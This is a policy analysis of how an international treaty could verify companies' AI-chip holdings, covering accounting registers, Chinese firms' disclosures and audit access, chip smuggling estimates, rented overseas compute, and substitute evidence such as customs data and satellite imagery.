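The precision a treaty needs depends on how many chips it allows. Suppose the invented company declares 5.2 million chips and hides another 260,000, equal to 5% of its declared stock:

| What the treaty requires | Permitted stock | Actual stock | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 5,200,000 | 5,460,000 | 5% |
| A cut of half | 2,600,000 | 2,860,000 | 10% |
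| A cut of 90% | 520,000 | 780,000 | 50% |
| A cut of 99% | 52,000 | 312,000 | 500% |

If hidden chips equal a share *u* of the declared stock, and the treaty cuts that stock by a share *c*, the excess is

*u ÷ (1 − c)*

Under a freeze, hiding 260,000 chips would gain the company little. After a 90% cut, the same hidden chips would give it 50% more chips than a rival that had complied. To keep the excess below 10% after such a cut, the verifier would have to account for all but 52,000 chips (1% of the original stock). The 15,000 missing chips in the example are within that limit, though they would equal 2.9% of the permitted stock.

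These percentages don't show what someone could do with the missing chips. For AI, the equivalent of a significant quantity of plutonium would depend on time as well as the number of chips. Scher and colleagues calculated that 16 H100s would need about two years to complete a training run large enough for their draft treaty to ban. The 15,000 missing chips would need about 19 hours if they were H100s and worked together as efficiently as the 16.

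A yearly balance is therefore far too slow to catch a large diversion before someone uses the chips. If the nuclear agency's timeliness goals were applied to chips, a large cluster would need almost continuous monitoring. It might not help the verifier if the missing chips were scattered across several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training, which spreads one job across sites, will allow many data centres to work as one.

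Governments don't agree on a single threshold. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* describes a US export rule, issued in November 2026, that uses a limit of 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100s. The draft treaty's limit outside monitored sites is 16 H100s. A yearly balance of totals could support a freeze, and perhaps a deep cut if the company had been honest about its opening count. It could support a 16-chip limit only if somebody explained almost every missing serial number.

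### Secrecy, cost, forgery and repairs

Companies would object first to the loss of commercial secrets. A full register shows how fast a company is growing, which chips it prefers and where it keeps them, and suppliers' invoices also show prices. The verifier doesn't need the prices, so the company could remove them. The rest could go to an accounting firm, which would compare the company's list with its suppliers' lists and report only the differences.

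The company could also commit to its register without handing it over. It would combine each line with a random number and run the result through a hash function, which produces a short code that can't feasibly be reversed. It would give inspectors the codes on 31 December. When they picked a line, it would reveal that line and its random number, and they would recalculate the code to check that the entry hadn't changed. In a sample of 1,040, they would see 0.02% of the register. But they would still learn the total, and the codes wouldn't prove that the company had listed every chip.

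Cost is a weaker objection for large companies. If each check took ten minutes, 1,040 checks would take about 22 eight-hour days, and 15,600 would take 325. Travel and delays would add time, but the nuclear template allows almost 2,700 inspector-days a year at a large plutonium plant. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) describes on-site inspections of exported chips as effective but too expensive to use routinely. Video inspections are cheaper, but an operator could stage them or fake the footage with AI. Avellar suggests starting with cheaper methods, such as measuring how quickly a chip responds to servers in known places, and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

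Forgery is harder to answer because a company can easily remove a line from its own register. Removing the matching entries at a Taiwanese foundry, a South Korean memory maker and a foreign customs office would be more difficult. A government organising the deception would need their help, and some of them are outside its control. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that hardware controls should make tampering evident rather than impossible, as nuclear safeguards do. That seems a reasonable standard for registers too. If companies deposited coded copies every year, starting before any agreement, they couldn't later rewrite old entries unnoticed, though they could have lied from the start.

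Repairs could create more confusion than theft would. If 3% of the company's chips failed each year, technicians would replace about 156,000, ten times the number unaccounted for. Each replacement removes one serial number and adds another, often without the finance department updating its register. A company could also label working chips as broken and send them to a cooperating repair firm.

The verifier would therefore need a repair log with the old serial number, the new one and the date. It could compare the log with the supplier's record of returned chips. The company would have to keep a chip on its books until the supplier confirmed that it had arrived.

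## What Chinese companies disclose and who can check it

A yearly chip balance depends on good records that someone outside the company can check. Chinese companies differ in how much they disclose. Alibaba tells investors about as much about its servers as Microsoft does, while ByteDance publishes no accounts. American observers often doubt that Chinese companies would keep good records or let anyone check them. Federal Reserve staff (2026), for example, treat their figures for China's AI clusters as lower bounds because coverage is limited and Chinese data are opaque, and they leave China out of their chart of planned clusters. That caution makes sense for the country as a whole but is unfair to some of the companies.

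### Listed and unlisted companies

Alibaba and Baidu are listed in both the United States and Hong Kong, so they file an annual report, Form 20-F, with the SEC. Tencent is listed in Hong Kong. Huawei and ByteDance, the company behind Douyin and TikTok, are private. In the table, PCAOB is the US audit regulator, and AFRC, the Accounting and Financial Reporting Council, is Hong Kong's. The capex figures are for 2024, except Alibaba's, which is for the year to March 2025.

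| | Alibaba | Tencent | Baidu | Huawei | ByteDance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex | About RMB 86 billion | About RMB 77 billion | About RMB 8 billion | Additions to property, in the notes | Not published |
| Line for computer equipment | Yes, with software | Yes, with other operating equipment | Yes | No, grouped with machinery | Not published |
| Useful life | Three to five years for computers | By class of asset | By class of asset | By class of asset | Not published |
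| Purchase commitments | Total for property and equipment | Total for capital spending | Total for capital spending | Total for capital spending | Not published |
| Auditor | PwC | PwC | EY | KPMG | Not public |
| Regulator with access to the audit | PCAOB and AFRC | AFRC | PCAOB | Chinese authorities | Chinese authorities, for mainland subsidiaries |

Alibaba's line item for computer equipment and software is as narrow as the one in Microsoft's annual report and more precise than Alphabet's disclosure, which gives only an approximate percentage for servers and network equipment. Tencent's line item is a little broader, but the company also announces its capex every quarter. On these points, Chinese companies do not disclose less than their US peers.

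Alibaba and Tencent disclose less to investors during the year, because neither has to file the detailed quarterly reports that the SEC requires of US companies. Alibaba also depreciates servers over a shorter period than Alphabet, which affects any estimate based on depreciation. A server that Alibaba bought in 2021 and depreciated over five years had a carrying amount of zero by the end of 2026, while Alphabet would still be depreciating an identical one. Like the US companies, Alibaba and Tencent don't disclose how many AI chips they own.

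Outsiders depend on leaks for information about ByteDance's capex. In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that ByteDance planned to spend about RMB 160 billion on capex in 2026, including RMB 85 billion on AI processors. If the report was right, the public knew more about chips' share of ByteDance's capex than of Alibaba's. But the figures were unaudited and covered only planned spending.

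### Huawei's chips for sale and for its own use

Huawei designs the Ascend processors, sells them and runs some of them in its own data centres. Google has been in roughly the same position since it began selling its Tensor Processing Units, but Huawei's shares are not listed on any exchange. Huawei says that 169,054 current and retired employees own the company. It publishes accounts every year, although no stock-exchange rule requires it to, and says that KPMG audited all the financial statements for 2025.

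Huawei follows international accounting standards, which, like the US rules, separate stock for sale from equipment that a company uses. A small example is Huawei Deutschland's *Jahresabschluss zum 31. Dezember 2025 und Lagebericht*, the audited accounts of its German subsidiary. At the end of 2025, the subsidiary had €3.0 million of IT hardware among its fixed assets, while its inventory included €54.2 million of merchandise and €18.5 million of unfinished products, so a reader can tell that it mainly sells equipment.

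The separation between inventory and property in the group's accounts is little help in counting Ascend chips, because neither category lists them separately. Inventory also includes phones, base stations and car components, and servers are grouped with factory machinery and other electronic equipment under property.

Huawei's revenue figures don't single out AI chips either. The company divides its 2025 revenue of CNY 880.9 billion among six segments, and the chips presumably belong to ICT Infrastructure. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expected about $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026. At the exchange rate in Huawei's report, that is CNY 84 billion, more than a fifth of ICT Infrastructure's 2025 revenue. Nvidia, by contrast, publishes its revenue from computing hardware, which Epoch AI uses as the starting point for its estimates of Nvidia chips.

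Chips that Huawei keeps for itself don't appear in its revenue. Transactions within the group can be large. Huawei's cloud business earned CNY 32.2 billion from outside customers in 2025, but CNY 72.1 billion including its work for other Huawei segments. More than half of its revenue therefore came from Huawei itself and was excluded from the consolidated total. Similarly, if the chip business supplies the cloud business with 50,000 processors, the group records no sale. It moves the processors from inventory to property and records them at what they cost to make, with no profit margin.

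Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia where Huawei owns the chips. By August 2026 the site had an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and had cost about $6.4 billion, including buildings. At the end of 2025 only one building was running, with 19,000 H100-equivalents and a cost of $1.6 billion (CNY 11 billion). That was less than 1% of Huawei's total assets of CNY 1,335 billion, so nobody outside the company could tell from the 2025 balance sheet if the site had been left out.

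The 2026 accounts should offer a better test. Epoch AI expected another building to open in late December, bringing the site's cost to $8.2 billion. This site alone should then have increased Huawei's property by as much as $6.6 billion (CNY 46 billion) during the year, less whatever Huawei had already recorded as construction in progress. A much smaller rise would need explaining, though the reason might be innocent, because Epoch AI estimates the chips' cost while Huawei records its own production cost.

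An audit of Huawei may also be more precise than an audit of Alphabet, because Huawei earns less. Five per cent of its 2025 operating profit is CNY 4.8 billion, or about $690 million. That would buy fewer than 9,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger's cost of $79,000 each. The number would be higher if Huawei hid only the chips and not the buildings around them, but it is still far below the roughly one million TPUs that fit within the same 5% at Alphabet.

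Unfinished chips are a particular problem at Huawei. The US House Select Committee on the CCP describes how the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made nearly 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon in Ascend processors. Sophgo, a Chinese design firm, ordered them as if for its own products, then diverted them to Huawei. SemiAnalysis calls this stock a "die bank" and says Huawei's production in 2024 and 2025 depended on it.

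The Ascend 910C uses two such dies, so 3 million would be enough for up to 1.5 million processors. Huawei would record the dies in its books as raw materials or work in progress. They would not appear in a declaration of finished chips, though Huawei could turn them into working processors whenever it had enough memory. A treaty would have to count dies, or at least require Huawei to report each batch it sent for assembly.

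Huawei probably has better records than it publishes. Its *2024 Annual Report* says it has developed ways to trace products through distribution and detect anomalies. The system is meant to stop tampering and forgery, but it probably also lets Huawei list which customers received Ascend chips.

### Who owns the Ascend chips

Epoch AI treats Chinese buyers of Ascend chips as a single group and leaves the division among companies for future work. It assigns every Ascend chip to this group because it has no evidence of significant sales abroad. Huawei has reportedly marketed Ascend chips to foreign customers in quantities in the low thousands, but most countries can buy faster and cheaper American chips, and the US government has warned that anyone who uses Ascend chips may face substantial penalties. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei sold everything it produced, which it says may not be correct.

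Counting Chinese companies as one group is a reasonable way to estimate a national total, but it means a verifier could not check any one company's declared Ascend holdings against an outside estimate, as it could for Microsoft's Nvidia holdings. The group also includes Huawei, which both made and owns the chips at Horinger.

More owners that publish nothing are about to appear. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek, an unlisted AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's projections for Horinger imply that each chip has about half the computing power of an H100, so DeepSeek would have roughly 78,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Huawei's whole site in August 2026. The timing depends on how fast Huawei can make the chips. Only Huawei's sales records and DeepSeek's books would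 show the transfer, and neither is public.

Other Chinese chip firms disclose more, including Cambricon, an AI chip designer listed in Shanghai. Mainland rules require a listed company that mainly sells physical goods to report how many units it produced, sold and held in stock during the year. Nvidia faces no such requirement in the US. The product categories can be broad, and a company may withhold information that involves state or commercial secrets, but these figures are still a better starting point for counting chips than revenue.

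Kunlunxin, Baidu's chip subsidiary, filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing in January 2026. Baidu's consolidated accounts leave out Kunlunxin's chip sales to Baidu, just as Huawei's leave out its internal transfers. But if Kunlunxin lists separately, it will have to publish its own accounts, in which Baidu is a customer. Hong Kong prospectuses normally give the revenue share of the five largest customers, and companies must separately disclose sales to a controlling shareholder. These disclosures would partly reveal Baidu's use of its own chips. Huawei has not listed its chip business, so it publishes no equivalent accounts for Ascend.

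The state telecom companies publish their computing capacity directly. At the end of 2024, China Mobile reported 29.2 exaFLOPS of AI computing, China Telecom 35 and China Unicom 17. An exaFLOPS is a billion billion operations a second. If all these figures refer to 16-bit arithmetic, the total is equivalent to

*81.2 exaFLOPS ÷ 989 teraFLOPS ≈ 82,000 H100s*

No US hyperscaler gives investors a comparable capacity figure. Readers can't derive a chip count from it, because the companies don't publish their mix of processors and operators sometimes include partners' machines that they can reach over the network. The figure is also outside the financial statements, so the auditor gives no opinion on it. But it is in the unit that a treaty would probably use, and a verifier could ask each company for the list of machines behind it.

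### Access to audit papers

An auditor's working papers record what it tested and found. For years, China refused to let the PCAOB inspect the papers of firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, even when the companies they audited sold shares in New York. Congress responded in December 2020 with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which bars a company's shares from US trading if the PCAOB can't inspect its auditor for three consecutive years. Congress later shortened the period to two years.

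In August 2022, the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. Under it, the PCAOB alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, and its inspectors could see complete audit papers and interview staff. The most sensitive details, such as personal data, were view-only. More than 30 inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn, examining eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. In seven of the eight, they found that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion. In December 2022, the PCAOB withdrew its finding that China was obstructing it.

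The arrangement is not guaranteed to last, because it depends heavily on both sides continuing to care about China's access to US investors. The PCAOB can make a new finding whenever China obstructs an inspection. That would restart the two-year clock, and China would lose that access as a result.

PCAOB inspections cover only audits of companies that file with the SEC, so the PCAOB can inspect PwC's work for Alibaba but not its work for Tencent or KPMG's work for Huawei. US law keeps inspection material confidential, so the PCAOB couldn't simply pass Alibaba's papers to a treaty verifier. Hong Kong's AFRC can investigate the Tencent audit, but it needs help from China's finance ministry to obtain papers held on the mainland.

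Chinese law blocks most other ways to check these disclosures. Article 177 of the Securities Law bars foreign regulators from gathering evidence directly in China and bars anyone from sending securities documents abroad without official consent. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires approval before anyone gives data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement body. Under 2023 rules, working papers that auditors produce on the mainland for overseas listings must stay there unless the authorities approve a transfer. A company must also get approval before it gives its auditor documents that contain state secrets, so the auditor might never learn of a government cluster if it counted as a state secret.

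Chinese regulators do punish auditors. In 2024, they fined PwC's mainland firm RMB 441 million and suspended it for six months over its audits of the property developer Evergrande, which had hugely overstated its revenue. But like American regulators after WorldCom, they were punishing overstatement, which hurts investors. They have no more practice than the Americans in looking for assets that a company left out of its accounts.

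### Smuggled chips

Even complete access to the five companies' accounts would not reveal all of China's chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Chinese customers have bought Nvidia chips equivalent to 400,000 H100s through official channels since 2022. Smugglers may have brought in more than that in 2024 and 2025 alone. Epoch AI's median estimate for those two years is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from about 300,000 to 1.6 million.

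Epoch AI combined two estimates to reach its figure. For the first, it added up the chips alleged in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undiscovered cases. This export-based estimate has a median of about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gives a median of about 700,000. Epoch AI averaged simulated values from both, with more weight on the export-based estimate.

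Most of the uncertainty comes from the undiscovered cases. Epoch AI thinks investigators and journalists have detected between 10% and 80% of the diverted chips, and bases its central guess of 25% partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the 282,000 were all genuine, the total would be about 350,000 at an 80% detection rate and 2.8 million at 10%. The market-based estimate is no more certain, since it assumes that a seller handles anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

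Other estimates are lower, though their ranges overlap with Epoch AI's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put the cumulative total at about 452,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's comparison. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smuggled chips supplied between 1% and 40% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%.

Epoch AI's figures imply that China's legal imports and domestic production total about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. A Chinese declaration that listed all of these chips but none of the smuggled ones would omit between a fifth and more than half of the country's actual stock. Under the 90% cut discussed earlier, the omitted chips would have far more computing power than all the chips China was allowed to keep.

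Buyers' accounts may include export-controlled chips more often than one would expect. Epoch AI notes that selling these chips isn't illegal within China. A Chinese company that bought a rack from a local reseller has an asset, an invoice and a tax deduction to claim, and no domestic law gives it a reason to keep the rack out of its register. But it has a reason to describe the rack vaguely, because an entry that named the chip could lead US investigators to the supplier. The House committee reports one case in which warehouse workers relabelled Nvidia chips with an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and declared them as adapters. Even an honest bookkeeper who copied such paperwork into the register would make a wrong entry.

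A verifier would also have to check companies outside the AI industry. One broker arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. Epoch AI counts it as 2,400 chips, 150 times the 16-chip threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A check of only Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and ByteDance would miss it.

If US prosecutors are right, physical inspection has failed here too. They allege that a co-founder of Super Micro and two associates diverted Nvidia-powered servers worth $2.5 billion towards China and fooled compliance auditors with dummy servers and fabricated documents. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly allege arrival for only $510 million of the servers. Super Micro is one of the server makers that Nvidia reportedly asked to check whether customers still had their machines. An inspector who counts boxes can miss dummy servers, but one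 who switches a server on and reads its processors' serial numbers probably won't.

### Compute rented abroad

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them. As of early 2026, US export controls generally allowed them to rent chips in other countries. The House committee cites reports that Alibaba was training its latest Qwen models in South-East Asian data centres, and that ByteDance was deploying about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud.

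Those B200s provide 90,000 H100-equivalents, at about 2.5 each, which is more than Huawei's Horinger site had in August 2026. The equipment cost more than $2.5 billion, about 25 times the value of the hardware that Aolani reportedly owned before the deal. If Aolani owns the chips, they belong on its balance sheet, and a declaration by site would count them towards Malaysia's total. ByteDance would record a lease or a service cost in accounts that it doesn't publish. Epoch AI also names ByteDance as a customer of Oracle, whose chips are already in the US companies' total.

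Nobody has a good estimate of how much compute Chinese companies rent in total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from the supply of chips and finds that owners offer about 9 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents for rent. That is a ceiling on what China could be renting, but it is several times China's whole domestic stock, so it rules out very little. Cloud companies' customer records would give a much better estimate, but the records would need to identify the real customer behind any intermediary.

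Tom's Hardware reports that US regulators require H200 chips ordered by Chinese customers to stay in China, while Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to reserve Nvidia hardware for their overseas operations. A company can't follow both instructions with the same H200, so any location it records in its register is likely to displease one of the two governments.

### Why Beijing might refuse

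China also has reasons to distrust American companies' accounts, including a national-security exception that the United States could use in secret and auditors who answer to an American regulator. Under the 2022 inspection agreement, American inspectors read Chinese audit papers but Chinese inspectors did not read American ones, although Chinese officials had described the agreement as reciprocal.

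Export controls discourage Chinese companies from disclosing what chips they use, which explains some of the opacity that American officials complain about. ByteDance's Malaysian cluster was apparently legal, but after reporters described it, the House committee cited it in a report as an argument for banning such rentals. The same report recommends that officials consider DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers for a trade blacklist.

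An agreement would therefore need to separate verification from enforcement. The United States could promise not to prosecute anyone or blacklist any company based on chips that China declared. Congress would dislike this, since it amounts to an amnesty for smugglers' customers. Without the promise, though, a truthful declaration would give US prosecutors evidence, and China would have a strong reason to leave smuggled chips out.

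### Records that could stand in for accounts

If Chinese accounts are missing or closed, other records could provide some of the same evidence. Beijing controls some of these records much more than others.

| Record | What it could confirm | Who controls it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese VAT invoices | Sales of servers between companies | Chinese tax authorities | A state that cheats can alter them |
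| Partner countries' customs data | Imports of servers | Governments on both sides | Rarely show the number of AI chips |
| Foreign suppliers' records | Dies, memory and finished chips | Companies outside China | Miss domestic production and front companies |
| Memory output | The most Ascend chips Huawei could make | Partly open to outside estimate | Depends on disputed figures |
| Satellite images | Large data centres and when they start | The verifier | Can't identify chips, and miss small sites |

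China's value-added tax records come closest to a full set of accounts. A business that wants to deduct the tax on a purchase needs an official invoice, which lists the goods and normally their quantity and price. The tax authorities hold these invoices centrally and can match the seller's record with the buyer's. The United States has no national equivalent. A verifier who could search the database for chip and server makers would learn more than Alibaba's published accounts reveal, and could also check ByteDance, DeepSeek and the maker of electrical appliances. But grey-market sellers may avoid issuing invoices or misdescribe the goods, and the verifier would depend on the Chinese government to run the search.

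Customs data are harder for one government to falsify because two countries record each shipment. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nuclear inspectors would call this a shipper–receiver difference. If the missing $3.2 billion consisted of the same mix of servers as in the Super Micro case, it would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the gap may be due to classification, since the exporter's statistics can list a different destination for goods that travel through Hong Kong. Although China has been accused of opacity, its official records of this trade were more complete than Malaysia's. The importer had no reason to hide the servers from Chinese customs.

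Customs data also change the national estimate. In its April 2026 ownership data, Epoch AI put Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. It later estimated from customs records and domestic production that about 10% of the computing power added since 2022 has ended up in China. The two figures measure different things over different periods, so the gap between them doesn't show how much smuggling took place. But a verifier who had only the ownership figure would have looked for about half as many chips.

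The supply of high-bandwidth memory may give the best limit on how many AI chips China could have made itself. Each Ascend processor needs stacks of this memory, and China produces little of it. The House committee cites an estimate that Chinese output in 2026 could supply 275,000 Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last, and calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's entire usable output in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. A tight limit on supply is much more useful than the loose one that capex gives, because it leaves room for fewer undeclared chips. If China could have made at most 275,000 chips and declared 250,000, it could be hiding no more than 25,000 of them. However, the limit depends on the accuracy of the memory estimate, and stockpiled foreign memory would raise it.

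Outsiders can examine a data centre in satellite images without anyone's permission. At Horinger, Epoch AI dated the opening of each building from images that showed finished cooling towers, moving fans and parked cars. It estimated electrical power from the cooling equipment, and used a local government's notice of a completed building inspection to predict when the next building would open. The conversion from power to chips is the weak step. Epoch AI's figures imply about 476 H100-equivalents per megawatt at Horinger, compared with 864 at the Abilene data centre in Texas, because Ascend chips do less work per watt. Applying the Abilene ratio to Horinger would give an estimate of 147,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000. The images would be consistent with either number, so a verifier would need to know which chips were inside.

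That requires a visit, and visits in China have been difficult. According to a letter from members of Congress, quoted by the House committee, US officials who want to check exported chipmaking tools need permission from the Chinese authorities, may wait weeks or months for it, and go under escort. A company could move many chips in that time. An agreement would need to set a deadline for access in hours, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol does.

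The 2022 audit agreement is a more promising model for checking the paperwork. Chinese and American accountants could meet in Hong Kong or another agreed place, each side with lists of the other's invoices, registers and delivery records. They could choose which companies to examine and read the sensitive entries on screen without copying them. China accepted these terms for eight audits in one autumn, in exchange for keeping its companies on American stock exchanges. For chip records, it would presumably want to see the American hyperscalers' registers in return.
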